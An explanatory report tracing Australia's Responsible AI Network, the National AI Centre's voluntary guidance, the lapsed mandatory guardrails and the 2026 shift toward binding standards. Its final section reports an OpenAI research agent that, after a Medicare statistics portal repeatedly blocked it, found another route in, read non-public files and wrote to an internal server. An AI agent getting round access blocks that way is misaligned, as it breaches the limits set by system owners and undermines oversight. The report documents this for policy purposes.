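# The Responsible AI Network and Australia's voluntary AI guidance

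## The network and the government agenda it joined

The Responsible AI Network is a program that helps Australian businesses use artificial intelligence ethically and safely. The National AI Centre, a federal government body, set it up and runs it, and outside organisations supply much of the expertise. Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, launched the network on 16 March 2023. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, coordinated the centre at the time.

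In the same period, the government was deciding whether AI needed new laws. It held a public consultation in 2023, responded to it in January 2024, and then issued guidance and proposed legal duties. It calls this work the Safe and Responsible AI agenda. The agenda includes the National AI Centre's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which sets out ten practices for organisations. The centre both runs the network and writes the government's voluntary guidance, so it is easy to mistake the centre's or the government's work for the network's.

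### What the network is

At the launch, CSIRO (2023) promised businesses guidance, tools, learning modules, expert coaching and a "national community of practice", a group of organisations that learn from one another. It organised the material under six "pillars": law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology. It also called the program a world first, but did not say what it had compared it with.

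The centre's director, Stela Solar, said the network was needed. Businesses had told the centre that they struggled with data quality, privacy and security, and that many found international standards hard to navigate. In *AI ethics alliance to put Australian businesses ahead of global curve*, the reporter Joseph Brookes quoted her predicting that a wave of new international standards would "catch the commercial sector by surprise". Businesses could join as members and use the network's material to reach what Brookes reported as a "base level" of responsible AI.

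The network started with nine knowledge partners, the organisations that supply its expertise:

- the Australian Industry Group, the Australian Information Industry Association and the Tech Council of Australia, which represent employers and technology companies
- the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA)
- Standards Australia
- The Ethics Centre
- three research groups: CSIRO's own digital research arm, Data61; the non-profit Gradient Institute; and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney

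Brookes noted that the list included no consumer or worker groups, although the centre was looking for more partners. The day after the launch, the Human Technology Institute's *HTI joins Responsible AI Network as knowledge partner* described the partner's job as working with other members, producing practical content and contributing expertise.

The network was not a regulator. CSIRO announced no power to inspect or license companies, and businesses faced no penalty from the network for ignoring its advice. The most formal instrument Solar mentioned to Brookes was a voluntary code that the network might develop later.

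Standards Australia, rather than the network, continued to write technical standards. Its experts also take part in the international bodies ISO and IEC. In *New network to boost responsible AI use by Australian industry*, the organisation counted 17 published AI standards and 26 more on the way. It planned workshops for the network.

The network is harder to distinguish from a lobby group, because several of its partners lobby governments professionally. They did so under their own names. When the government released its discussion paper in June 2023, the Tech Council of Australia responded with *Tech Council welcomes discussion on safe and responsible AI*, in which its chief executive, Kate Pounder, called for "fit-for-purpose" regulation. In its *HTI Submission to the DISR Discussion Paper*, the Human Technology Institute urged the government to adopt a strong strategic framework for regulating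 AI. Neither text is evidence of a position that the network held.

### The centre's place in government

The centre is older than the network and has had two host organisations. The Morrison government created it within Data61 as part of a $124.1 million AI Action Plan, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future*. Its first task was to coordinate the country's AI expertise and connect smaller companies with the people and tools they lacked.

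The National AI Centre was founded in 2021, the year given in iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*. The minister's launch announcement named Solar as director and quoted CSIRO's chief executive. CSIRO (2021) used the same quotation in its statement on her appointment, dated 14 December 2021. Worrall (2025), the centre's responsible AI lead, gave the year as 2022 on a slide about Australia's response to AI. That date probably comes from Solar's start date, which is January 2022 in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The National Artificial Intelligence Centre is launched*.

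The centre moved from CSIRO to the industry department on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*. That year's budget had provided $21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" centre and an AI advisory body, both inside the department, according to iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024). InnovationAus' *AI adoption centres finally unveiled* reported at the time that the network had moved too. Solar left later in 2024, and a former chief technology officer of Microsoft Australia took over the centre.

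Until mid-2024 a science agency hosted the network, at some distance from the officials drafting AI policy. Since then one department has been responsible for the network, the voluntary guidance and the policy work, so the move matters when reading the documents.

### What the network did after its launch

On 22 June 2023 the centre released *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, which CSIRO (2023) called the first major publication to come through the network. The eight principles date from 2019 and are voluntary. Under them, AI systems should serve human, societal and environmental wellbeing, respect human-centred values, treat people fairly, protect privacy and security, work reliably and safely, be transparent and explainable, let people contest their outcomes, and have identifiable people who are accountable for them.

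Principles of that kind give companies little practical guidance. Gradient Institute wrote the report for the centre to help provide it. The report covers practices such as impact assessments, data curation, fairness measures, pilot studies and staff training, and explains how each one works, where it fits in an organisation and which roles have to carry it out. Some of the advice is very simple. Bill Simpson-Young, Gradient Institute's chief executive, gave the example of telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. Fairness is harder, because what counts as a fair outcome depends on what the system does and whom it can hurt. He said a system's owner has to consult the people it affects, along with legal and subject experts, and decide what fairness means for that use.

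CSIRO justified the report by citing the Responsible AI Index, a survey in which 82 per cent of businesses believed they were practising AI responsibly but less than 24 per cent had measures in place to do so. One partner, connected to the centre through the network, wrote the report and published it jointly with the centre under a Creative Commons licence.

Most of the network's other recorded work was teaching. CSIRO's *Workshop recordings* begins with an introduction to AI standards, held with Standards Australia on 23 May 2023. Later sessions covered responsible AI engineering with Data61, large language models with Gradient Institute, and generative AI with the Tech Council and Microsoft. The Australian Human Rights Commission and National Australia Bank, which were not on the partner list, used a network webinar to present a tool for assessing the human rights risks of AI systems.

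The network also collected material written by others. CSIRO's *Responsible AI Network resources archive* includes a World Economic Forum summary of the European Union's AI Act, papers from the OECD, a review template from the software company Atlassian, and design guides from Microsoft and Google. The collection was useful to small firms with no compliance staff, but the network should not get credit for the contents.

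The archive lists seven pillars instead of six, so the centre seems to have added the seventh, design, while it was still at CSIRO. The National AI Centre's *About the network* keeps all seven and now lists ten knowledge partners, of which the Governance Institute is the new one. The network seems to have stayed active after the centre moved. The government expected four new AI Adopt centres, which train small and medium-sized businesses, to take part in it, and in June 2025 Worrall was still inviting audiences to join.

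The latest dated event on the centre's page is AI Week, from 24 to 30 November 2025, so the network still had a public presence late that year. It is much less clear how active the network is now, because the page has no membership figures and several of its "recent resources" come from the centre or from Fifth Quadrant, a research firm that is not a partner.

### The discussion paper of June 2023

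On 1 June 2023, eleven weeks after the network's launch, the department released *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the discussion paper that began the agenda. According to *Mind the Gap*, by the law firm Cornwalls, the paper aimed to find gaps in Australia's existing governance of AI and to identify further mechanisms that might fill them. "Governance" included voluntary measures as well as regulation. The paper covered the whole economy and included automated decision-making, even by systems that might not count as AI. Its 20 questions fall under six headings.

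| Heading | Questions | What the department asked |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 1 | Whether respondents agree with the paper's definitions |
| Potential gaps | 2–4 | Which risks existing regulation misses; what further non-regulatory initiatives could support responsible AI; how to coordinate governance across government |
| Responses suitable for Australia | 5 | Which other countries' measures Australia could adapt |
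| Target areas | 6–11 | Whether public and private sectors need different rules; how agencies can improve their own practice; when generic or technology-specific solutions work better; where transparency matters most and whether to mandate it; whether to ban any uses, and by what criteria; how to raise public trust |
| Implications and infrastructure | 12–13 | How bans would affect the technology sector and trade; what changes Australia's systems for checking conformity would need |
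| Risk-based approaches | 14–20 | Whether to scale duties to risk; the benefits and limits of doing so; whether it suits some sectors or organisations better; what elements it should have; how to fit it into existing assessments; how to apply it to general-purpose systems such as large language models; whether to make it voluntary or mandatory, and for whom |

The last question is the one that the rest of the agenda kept returning to. It asked whether a risk-based approach should be "a voluntary or self-regulation tool" or a legal requirement, and whether it should bind developers, deployers or both. (A developer builds an AI system; a deployer uses or supplies one to provide a product or service.)

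The third question was the closest to the network's work, since the network was the kind of non-regulatory initiative the question covered. None of the 20 questions names the network, and Husic did not name it in his announcement. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI*, he instead cited $41 million in the latest budget for the centre and for a program to help smaller businesses adopt AI.

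The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) told its minister, in a submission it later disclosed, that the government had consulted on AI regulation since March 2022. That was under the previous government and a year before the network existed, so the eleven weeks should not be read as cause and effect.

### The interim response of January 2024

The consultation was originally due to close on 26 July 2023 but ran until 4 August. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received 510 submissions, 448 of them public, according to its *Published responses* page. Individuals sent about a fifth, the largest share of any group. The department also heard from 345 people at a virtual town hall and more than 200 at roundtables.

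The Australian Government replied on 17 January 2024 with *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. Its main finding was that existing rules do not fully deal with the risks of AI. The government wrote in the opening pages that the current framework "likely does not sufficiently address known risks", but left out "likely" in its later list of conclusions. It reasoned that existing laws do too little to prevent harm, and that AI's speed and scale can make some harms irreversible. It worried most about high-risk uses and about frontier models, the most capable general systems. It considered that many other uses, such as monitoring biodiversity or automating internal paperwork, needed no regulatory response.

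Almost everyone who made a submission wanted the government to act, and they broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. However, industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones, perhaps a dedicated AI act. Respondents generally supported a risk-based approach but disagreed about what "high-risk" meant, and some warned that companies assessing themselves would underestimate the danger.

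The actions that followed were cautious. The government said it would consider and consult on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, focused on testing, transparency and accountability. It uses "guardrail" to mean a practice it expects of organisations that develop or deploy AI. It said it would start work with industry on voluntary labels and watermarks for AI-generated material, and look at suggestions for strengthening other laws alongside reforms to privacy and online safety rules already under way. It would also keep the commitments it had made at the first global AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It pointed to existing spending on AI, including $21.6 million to expand the centre's remit, and left open the possibility of an AI investment plan.

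*Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* (2024), by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, called the government's response "light on detail" but concluded that the government would seek to regulate high-risk AI. That conclusion goes slightly further than the response itself, in which the government was still considering whether mandatory safeguards were appropriate.

The government set up a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails and said it might consider a permanent body later. It funded a permanent body in the 2024 budget but then dropped the plan, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (December 2025).

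The government action that bears most directly on the network was a request that the centre work with industry on a voluntary AI Safety Standard, which would bring the many existing AI principles, guidelines and frameworks together in a single source. Businesses had told the government that they could not find their way through this material and needed principles turned into practical steps. Solar had described much the same difficulty at the network's launch, and Gradient Institute's report had tackled part of it. The network's name does not appear in the plain-text copy of the government's response held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, although that copy may lack footnotes and tables. CSIRO still coordinated the centre when the government made the request, but by the time the centre published the standard in September 2024, it was part of the department that had run the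 consultation.

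## What the voluntary guidance asks and what the network contributed

The National AI Centre published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* on 5 September 2024, less than eight months after the government asked for it. The standard has ten guardrails, and an organisation must adopt all of them to adopt it in full. Some of the work, such as writing an AI policy, covers the whole organisation. Organisations must repeat the rest for each AI system.

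### The ten guardrails

The guardrails fall into four groups by function.

| Function | Guardrails | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Managing AI across the organisation | 1, 2 | Names an owner for its use of AI, writes a strategy and trains staff; decides how much risk it will accept and assesses each system against that |
| Controlling each system | 3, 4, 5 | Protects the system and its data; tests it before release and monitors it afterwards; gives a competent person the authority to intervene |
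| Dealing with the people affected | 6, 7, 10 | Tells people when AI is involved; lets them challenge its use or results; consults them about harm, bias and accessibility |
| Sharing information and keeping evidence | 8, 9 | Exchanges information with suppliers and customers; keeps an inventory of its AI systems and records that outsiders can check |

The guardrails depend on each other. An organisation first works out whom a system could affect and how it could harm them (guardrail 10), and uses the answers to assess the risk (guardrail 2). It then turns each harm into a measurable criterion and tests the system against it (guardrail 4). The person accountable for the system decides whether to deploy it, and the organisation records the results in the inventory (guardrail 9).

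Under the standard, organisations "must" protect their data and keep records, but the National AI Centre also states that the standard creates no new legal duties. The strict wording probably reflects the laws the government was considering. The centre aligned the first nine guardrails closely with the duties proposed for high-risk AI, and told organisations that regulators might one day want to see their records.

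The centre overstated what the standard does when it assured businesses on its web page that if they followed the standard, "they will also comply with international laws". The standard mainly follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. Neither is a law, and the centre warns in the standard that organisations may also have to obey other countries' laws.

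### Why the centre started with deployers

The guardrails apply to both developers and deployers, but most of the detail in the 2024 text is for deployers. The centre said that deployers are most of the Australian businesses using AI, and that feedback during drafting showed they needed guidance most. It left the more complex advice for developers to the next version.

This created a problem because most deployers buy their systems from someone else and cannot see how the developer built them. The centre tried to reach developers through contracts by including procurement advice with every guardrail except the first. A deployer should find out how its supplier manages risk and data, agree on who will monitor the system and who will handle complaints, and put those terms in the contract. Under guardrail 8, the developer should tell the deployer about the system's capabilities and limits, its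 test results, its known risks and biases, and how its training data was handled. The deployer should report faults and unexpected bias to the developer.

The centre was too optimistic when it wrote that this approach "will ensure" that suppliers and developers follow the guardrails. A contract binds only a supplier who agrees to sign it, and a small firm buying a standard product from a large technology company has little power to change the terms. Developers may also withhold commercially sensitive information.

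In one of the centre's fictional examples, EcoRetail, a chain of 15 stores, considers using facial recognition to catch shoplifters. The vendor's system is 99 per cent accurate, which means about three wrong identifications a day among 300 visitors. Staff then discover that accuracy falls to 95 per cent for some racial groups, so errors are five times as common for them. The vendor cannot explain where it got its data or what it has done about bias, and EcoRetail decides not to use the system. For many deployers, refusing to buy a system is probably the strongest protection that the procurement advice offers.

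### The warehouse example

The centre's most detailed example of testing is about ManufaxCo, a fictional manufacturer that has built its own system to prevent accidents. The system uses cameras to look for spills, obstructions and people entering unsafe areas. It alerts staff when it finds a hazard, and workers can give it spoken commands.

ManufaxCo's risk assessment raises concerns about reliability, fairness and privacy, and the company sets criteria for each. For fairness, the system must understand at least 90 per cent of spoken commands across different accents and dialects. For privacy, it must pass an audit. Reliability is more complicated, because a missed hazard could injure someone while a false alarm stops work for nothing. ManufaxCo therefore sets two limits:

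- **Recall**, the share of real hazards that the system detects, must be greater than 0.9.
- **The false discovery rate**, the share of stop-works that are unnecessary, must be less than 0.3.

Suppose a test contains 99 hazards and the system detects 90 of them. Its recall is about 90.9 per cent, which passes because recall has to be above 90 per cent. If every alarm stops work, the system can also raise at most 38 false alarms, which would make 38 of its 128 stops unnecessary, or about 29.7 per cent. With 39 false alarms, the share would rise to about 30.2 per cent and the system would fail.

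The second limit is harder to meet when real hazards are rare, as they should be in a well-run factory. If a trial includes only seven hazards and the system catches them all, three false alarms bring the rate to exactly 0.3, which is a fail. The first limit, a recall above 0.9, lets the system miss almost one hazard in ten, and the centre does not explain why that would be safe enough. Under guardrail 4, a real company would have to record its reasons for choosing that number.

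ManufaxCo stages hazards to test detection, and counts false alarms in a small pilot under full human supervision. The pilot produces too many false alarms, which the developers trace to differences between the training data and the pilot plant, such as lighting, camera angles and wall colour. They get new data and test again. Meanwhile, workers report that the system has trouble recognising their speech, particularly workers from multicultural backgrounds, so the company switches to another vendor's voice recognition model. The people accountable for the system approve it only after these changes.

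A month after deployment, monitoring reveals another fault, a badly calibrated camera. ManufaxCo fixes it and extends the system to more warehouses, where accidents fall and the system meets all its criteria. Then the warehouses bring in new machinery and materials. The system does not recognise the new hazards because its training data contained nothing like them, and workers report several near misses. The company updates the data, then retrains and retests the model. Before the final rollout, a separate internal team finds blind spots and recommends moving some cameras.

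The example is a good argument for monitoring, because the near misses happened after the system had passed every test. It is not evidence that the guardrails prevent accidents, because the centre invented the company and its results.

### Who contributed to the 2024 standard

The best evidence of the network's role is the list of acknowledgements at the end of the standard. The centre thanks three groups there:

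- the network's partners, for "guidance and input into the consultation process"
- organisations and individuals that reviewed the draft, including the competition regulator, the eSafety Commissioner and Standards Australia
- Data61, the Human Technology Institute and Gradient Institute, for contributing "extensive knowledge, experience and expertise" to the creation of the standard

The centre credits the network only with helping the consultation on the standard, where it was a channel for consulting industry and other groups. Three of the network's founding partners, Data61, the Human Technology Institute and Gradient Institute, had a role closer to that of co-authors, but the centre credits them separately, as its own partners.

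The standard's list of network partners also differs from the lists in CSIRO's launch announcement, *Australia announces world first responsible AI Network to uplift industry*, and on the centre's undated page about the network.

| Organisation | Partner at the 2023 launch | Credit in the 2024 standard | On the centre's network page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Industry Group, Australian Information Industry Association, CEDA, Tech Council of Australia, The Ethics Centre | Yes | Network partner, consultation | Yes |
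| Standards Australia | Yes | Reviewed the draft | Yes |
| Data61, Gradient Institute, Human Technology Institute | Yes | Helped create the standard | Yes |
| Governance Institute of Australia | No | Network partner, consultation | Yes |
| Australian Institute of Company Directors, Choice, Thinkplace, Responsible AI at Scale Think Tank | No | Network partner, consultation | No |

The most interesting addition is Choice, a consumer group. Brookes had noted at the launch that the network had no consumer or worker groups. By 2024 the centre had added a consumer group, at least for this consultation, but the list still had no union. Choice is missing from the National AI Centre's network page, and it is unclear whether it left or was never a regular knowledge partner. The 2024 list may only show who took part in the consultation through the network. It gives no details of what any partner advised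 or what the centre changed as a result, so the network's influence on the text is hard to judge.

### From ten guardrails to six practices

The centre began work on the next version in late 2024. The result, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), came out on 21 October 2025 with six practices:

1. Make named people accountable for AI.
2. Work out how AI could affect people, and plan for it.
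3. Assess the risks and keep them under control.
4. Tell people when and how they are dealing with AI.
5. Test AI systems before release and keep monitoring them.
6. Make sure that people can oversee and override AI.

The National AI Centre had been consulting on how to extend the 2024 standard to developers, but much of the feedback was about making it simpler. The centre reported that technical experts and people with more experience of AI valued the standard as a benchmark for their own practices. Most industry stakeholders wanted advice that was shorter, easier to act on and suitable for non-technical readers, particularly in small and medium-sized businesses. Some also asked for more help with buying AI systems and labelling AI-generated content. The centre also cited the 2025 Responsible AI Index, which had again found a gap between what organisations said and what they did.

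These groups wanted different things, so the National AI Centre wrote two versions. The shorter one, *Foundations*, is for organisations in the early stages of adopting AI. It contains 30 actions, 13 for getting started and 17 as next steps. A business begins with actions such as appointing a senior leader to oversee AI, listing its AI systems, asking suppliers for proof of testing and making sure a person can shut a system down. It can leave more demanding work, such as independent testing, until later.

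The longer version, *Implementation practices*, is for governance professionals and technical experts. Bloch, Guyot and Griffith write in *Governance doesn't stand still*, a guide from the law firm Allens, that this version suits organisations that have mature governance, develop their own technology or use AI in high-risk ways.

The longer version also contains the advice for developers that the National AI Centre had postponed in 2024, marked with a label. Developers should give deployers a way to report unexpected behaviour, and should build in ways for people to intervene while a system is running. Developers of general-purpose AI should also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and increase the testing as their models become more capable. They should share their risk assessments and information about their training data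 with customers, researchers and regulators. In 2024 the centre had relied mostly on deployers to get information from developers, so this advice extends the earlier guidance, although it is still voluntary.

### What happened to the old guardrails

The centre says it integrated all the practices from the 2024 standard into the longer version. To help organisations that had used the standard, it published a "crosswalk", a table that matches each old clause with a new one.

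Guardrail 4, on testing and monitoring, has 15 numbered clauses, 11 of which map at least partly to practice 5. Practice 5 has almost the same subject, but the new text is much less specific. The 2024 standard told organisations to link each criterion to a potential harm, set a threshold, explain in writing why it was adequate, and test on representative data that they had not used in training. The crosswalk maps all of these instructions to a single item, 5.1.2, which tells organisations to define clear criteria and test methods that reflect the intended use and risks, and then to test before deployment. The item does not mention written justifications or separate test data.

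The 2025 guidance also omits the ManufaxCo example. A company building a similar system would learn less about testing from it than from the standard it replaced. Most businesses do not build such systems, and many of them had asked for shorter guidance.

Guardrail 7, on challenging AI decisions, was kept almost unchanged. Most of it is now part of practice 2, under which organisations still need a process for people to raise concerns, ask for a remedy and get a response. The duty to put someone in charge of complaints moved to practice 1.

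Readers will have trouble finding this with the crosswalk, though, because some of its references are wrong. It lists the complaints process under item 2.3.1a instead of 2.2.1a, and reviewing complaints under item 2.4.2 instead of 2.3.2 (practice 2 has no section 2.4). The centre probably took the numbers from an earlier draft. The errors are in both the original October 2025 document and the version now on ai.gov.au, so anyone updating an AI policy will need to check the text of each item rather than rely on the numbers.

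### Who contributed to the 2025 guidance

Gradient Institute developed *Foundations* and its templates with the National AI Centre, according to the centre's *Acknowledgements*. Gradient Institute's *New Guidance for AI Adoption* describes its role in the same words. More than 160 organisations took part in consultations on the longer version. The centre also thanked Data61, the Human Technology Institute and Gradient Institute for their expertise, as it had in 2024.

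Data61's privacy technology group reported in CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre* that it had led the work on sections 4.2 and 4.4, which cover the transparency of AI systems and of AI-generated content.

The National AI Centre's current contributors page on ai.gov.au, *Recognising our contributors*, does not name the network. The original acknowledgements do not name it either, so the centre did not drop the name when it moved the guidance to a new site.

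The network may still have played a part in the 2025 guidance, since some of its partners were probably among the 160 organisations, which the centre did not list. The centre thanked the network by name for its help with the 2024 standard but did not do so in 2025. Three founding partners contributed to both the standard and the 2025 guidance.

### The Essential AI practices

The guidance is now on AI.gov.au, a website the department launched through the centre. Digital Watch's *Australia launches national AI platform 'AI.gov.au'* described the site as a central source of guidance and tools for businesses and not-for-profits. The six practices have a new name there, the National AI Centre's *Essential AI practices*, but both versions of the guidance are still dated October 2025.

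The centre has added a third guide to the collection, on being clear about AI use. It helps organisations decide when and how to tell customers, staff and the public that they have used AI to create or change content. Some of the people consulted in 2024 and 2025 had asked for advice on this.

The status of the 2024 standard took longer to settle. Bloch and colleagues wrote soon after the new guidance came out that it replaced the standard, while the centre said only, on a page updated in December 2025, that the guidance "evolves" it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has since posted a notice that the Essential AI practices have replaced the standard, which is no longer in use.

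The implementation guide still tells organisations to keep a register of their AI systems with enough detail to "support future conformance assessments". The phrase probably comes from the government's earlier plans for regulation, which in 2024 included compliance checks for high-risk AI.

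## Mandatory guardrails: the 2024 proposal and what became of it

The government released the voluntary standard on 5 September 2024, along with a proposals paper describing ten mandatory guardrails. These would be legal duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. The government had said in its interim response that it would consider such duties. It now asked the public how to define "high-risk", whether it had chosen the right duties, and what kind of law should contain them. Submissions closed on 4 October.

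The ten duties never became law. During 2025 the government relied instead on existing laws and voluntary guidance. In 2026 it announced binding rules again, but mostly for different companies.

### Which AI counted as high-risk

For most AI, the government proposed to look at what an organisation uses a system for. According to the Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary*, the test covered "known or foreseeable uses" and had six principles. Five describe kinds of harm:

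- unjustified harm to a person's human rights
- harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- legal effects on a person, defamation, or effects of similar significance
- harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- harm to the wider economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

Under the sixth principle, an assessor weighs how severe and widespread those harms could be. The government also considered listing high-risk uses, as some other countries do. A list is easier for a business to check, but it can miss uses its drafters did not foresee.

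Some AI systems are high-risk on any reasonable reading of the principles. One example is a system that a hospital uses to choose which emergency patients doctors see first, because a wrong answer could kill someone and the system affects every emergency patient.

The warehouse system in the 2024 standard is harder to classify. ManufaxCo, the centre's fictional manufacturer, uses cameras to detect spills and other hazards. If the system misses one, a worker could get hurt, which points towards high-risk. However, the cameras only add to existing precautions, so a missed spill leaves workers no worse off than they would be without the system, unless they have come to rely on it. Many spills would cause only minor injuries, though a person who walks in front of a forklift could die. Careful assessors could disagree about whether the possible harm is severe enough to make the system high-risk.

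If the system were high-risk, ManufaxCo would have to meet all ten duties and prove that it had; otherwise it would have none. A company that assesses itself has an incentive to rate its risk as low. The Tech Council of Australia pointed out that the government had not settled the thresholds or who would apply them.

A test based on uses does not work well for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because a developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with them. The government therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, whatever their use. The proposal would have covered the large foreign developers as well as the Australian organisations that buy their products.

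### The ten duties and their voluntary twins

The first nine duties were almost word for word the first nine voluntary guardrails, including accountability, testing and record keeping. The tenth voluntary guardrail is to consult the people affected by an organisation's AI, whereas the tenth mandatory duty was to carry out conformity assessments, which demonstrate and certify that a system meets the guardrails. The government probably chose a different tenth item for each set because certification matters most when there is a law to enforce. Consultation is also harder to certify than a test result or a record.

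The ten proposed legal duties did not include a general obligation to consult affected people, but companies would still have had to consider the risks to them and give them a way to complain.

The other nine guardrails matched deliberately. The centre told businesses in the 2024 standard that it was setting expectations for future legislation. A company with high-risk AI that started early could build its inventory, testing process and complaints system at its own pace, and would need to add only the conformity assessment when the law arrived. The best reason to start early was to keep records, because a company that does not write down how it tested a system in 2024 may be unable to reconstruct the evidence two years later.

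However, this reason applied only to organisations that expected the law to cover them. A shop that used AI to write product descriptions had little to prepare for. The reason also depended on the government going ahead. Once that seemed unlikely, a company could still benefit from better testing and record keeping, but it no longer gained a head start on a legal deadline.

### Three ways to make the duties law

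The government left open how it would legislate, and offered three options:

- **Amend existing laws.** Parliament would add the guardrails to current laws where they were needed. Regulators that already knew an industry could enforce them, but businesses in different industries might end up with different rules.
- **Pass framework legislation.** Parliament would define the guardrails once and adapt existing laws across the economy to fit. This would make the rules more consistent while keeping the existing regulators.
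- **Pass an AI Act.** A single new law would apply the guardrails to the whole economy, including areas where no existing regulator had clear responsibility for AI.

The Tech Council of Australia welcomed both the proposals and the voluntary standard. It supported options that used the expertise of established regulators, which suggests that it preferred one of the first two options to an AI Act. It arranged briefings for its members and planned its own submission. The council was a founding partner of the Responsible AI Network, but it took this position on behalf of the technology companies it represents.

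### The AI Expert Group

The government took advice on the proposals from the temporary AI Expert Group it had set up after the interim response. This group was separate from the network, though some of the same people were involved in both. Bill Simpson-Young, the chief executive of Gradient Institute, sat on the expert group. His institute was also a founding partner of the network and helped create the voluntary standard.

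The expert group advised the government on what the law should require, while the network helped businesses use AI responsibly under existing law. Simpson-Young's membership shows that a network partner had a route into the policy work, but not that the network itself advised on the mandatory guardrails. A simpler explanation for the close match between the two sets of guardrails is that by September 2024 the centre was part of the department responsible for the proposals.

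### How the proposal lapsed

The proposal gained support in parliament before it stalled. In November 2024 the Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended the third option, a dedicated, economy-wide law for high-risk AI. The committee's recommendations, which did not bind the government, also called for defining high-risk uses by principles, with a list of examples that explicitly included general-purpose models.

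The government did not introduce such a law. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* later reported that the government had "dumped plans in 2025" for an AI Act and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards instead. This describes the outcome fairly, but "plans" is a little strong because an AI Act was only one of the three options in the proposals paper.

The October 2025 guidance created no legal duties, although it still referred in passing to future conformance assessments. On 2 December 2025, the government released its National AI Plan, which explained how it now intended to deal with AI risks.

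In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Australian Government mentioned neither the mandatory guardrails nor the three legal options. It wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and that existing regulators would stay responsible for harms in their own areas. It promised "targeted laws where needed" and said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

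In January 2024 the government had concluded that existing laws did too little to prevent harm from AI. In the plan's safety chapter it described those laws as strong and largely technology-neutral, without explaining why it had become more confident in them. The evidence it cited included a Treasury review of consumer law, which found that Australians have the same protections for AI products as for other goods and services. That is reassuring about faulty products, but it does not address the earlier concern that some harms are irreversible, which makes a later remedy too late.

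The main new institution in the chapter was an AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models, share what it learned and advise regulators, who would tell it about gaps in the law. The institute would support the regulators rather than replace them. For businesses, the government pointed to the six practices in the 2025 guidance and to the centre's guide on AI-generated content. The chapter mentioned the centre several times but did not mention the Responsible AI Network.

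### The turn to binding rules in July 2026

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new approach at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory" (Albanese, 2026). He also set up an Office of AI in his department, with immediate effect, to coordinate the design of the standards and other ministers' work on AI.

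Albanese used the word "mandatory" when talking about data centres. In March the government had published expectations for large AI data centres, and he now wanted to turn them into law. Operators would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs and minimise their water use. He also promised that the law would let artists and journalists control whether AI companies train on their work. He did not revive the ten guardrails, and said it was "not our goal" to legislate for every possible risk.

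The timetable was also uncertain. In the speech, Albanese said the government would aim to bring legislation to parliament early in 2027, but the accompanying press release, the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, said the government expected to have the standards legislated by then. A bill can take many months to pass after it is introduced.

Observers disagreed about how big a change this was. Information Age called it a policy pivot. The legal scholar Rita Matulionyte, in an article published by the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, read it as a decision to avoid "hard regulation (such as mandatory AI guardrails)" and use softer standards. Both readings were partly right, because the government was proposing hard rules for people who build data centres but, in that speech, no general duties for a hospital or a bank that uses AI.

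Some of the missing detail came the following week. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*, dated 21 July, covered a joint statement by six ministers. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* contained five main commitments, and they were at very different stages:

| Area | What the government said it would do |
|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Legislate to make AI companies build in safety and act on potential harm |
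| Privacy | Consult on a second round of reforms |
| Work | Pursue AI safety through a forum on AI in the workplace |
| Consumer law | Examine options on risks such as surveillance pricing and purchases made by AI agents |
| Automated decisions | Develop a framework to regulate their use in federal agencies |

The duty of care was the only clear promise of a new law for AI companies. The ministers also reported that the AI Safety Institute had begun to test frontier systems, formed research partnerships with CSIRO, and finished a project with Gradient Institute on the risks of many AI agents interacting. CSIRO and Gradient Institute had long ties to the network, but they were doing this frontier safety work with the AI Safety Institute.

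### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026, four weeks before Albanese's speech, an AI agent run by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not yet know about the incident when he gave the speech. Albanese disclosed it on 24 September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

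OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. After the portal blocked the agent several times, it looked for and found another way to get the information, and read both public and non-public files. Services Australia, which runs the portal, said the agent had also written files to an internal server. Albanese said investigators had found no evidence of access to personal information or of a wider breach of the agency's network, but had not finished their work.

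He was just as critical of what OpenAI did afterwards. The company did not tell the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, and did so by emailing a public mailbox. Services Australia took until 15 September to report the message to the national cyber security centre, and the responsible minister and Albanese's office heard about it only several days later.

Albanese set up a taskforce to review the incident, referred it to a parliamentary committee on AI, and said it would inform the government's planned legislation. He called it "a clear illustration" of why Australia needed standards. The incident cannot have prompted the July announcement, since ministers learned of it two months later, but it did affect what the standards would cover. By November the government was planning detailed safety duties for the companies that build the most capable models.

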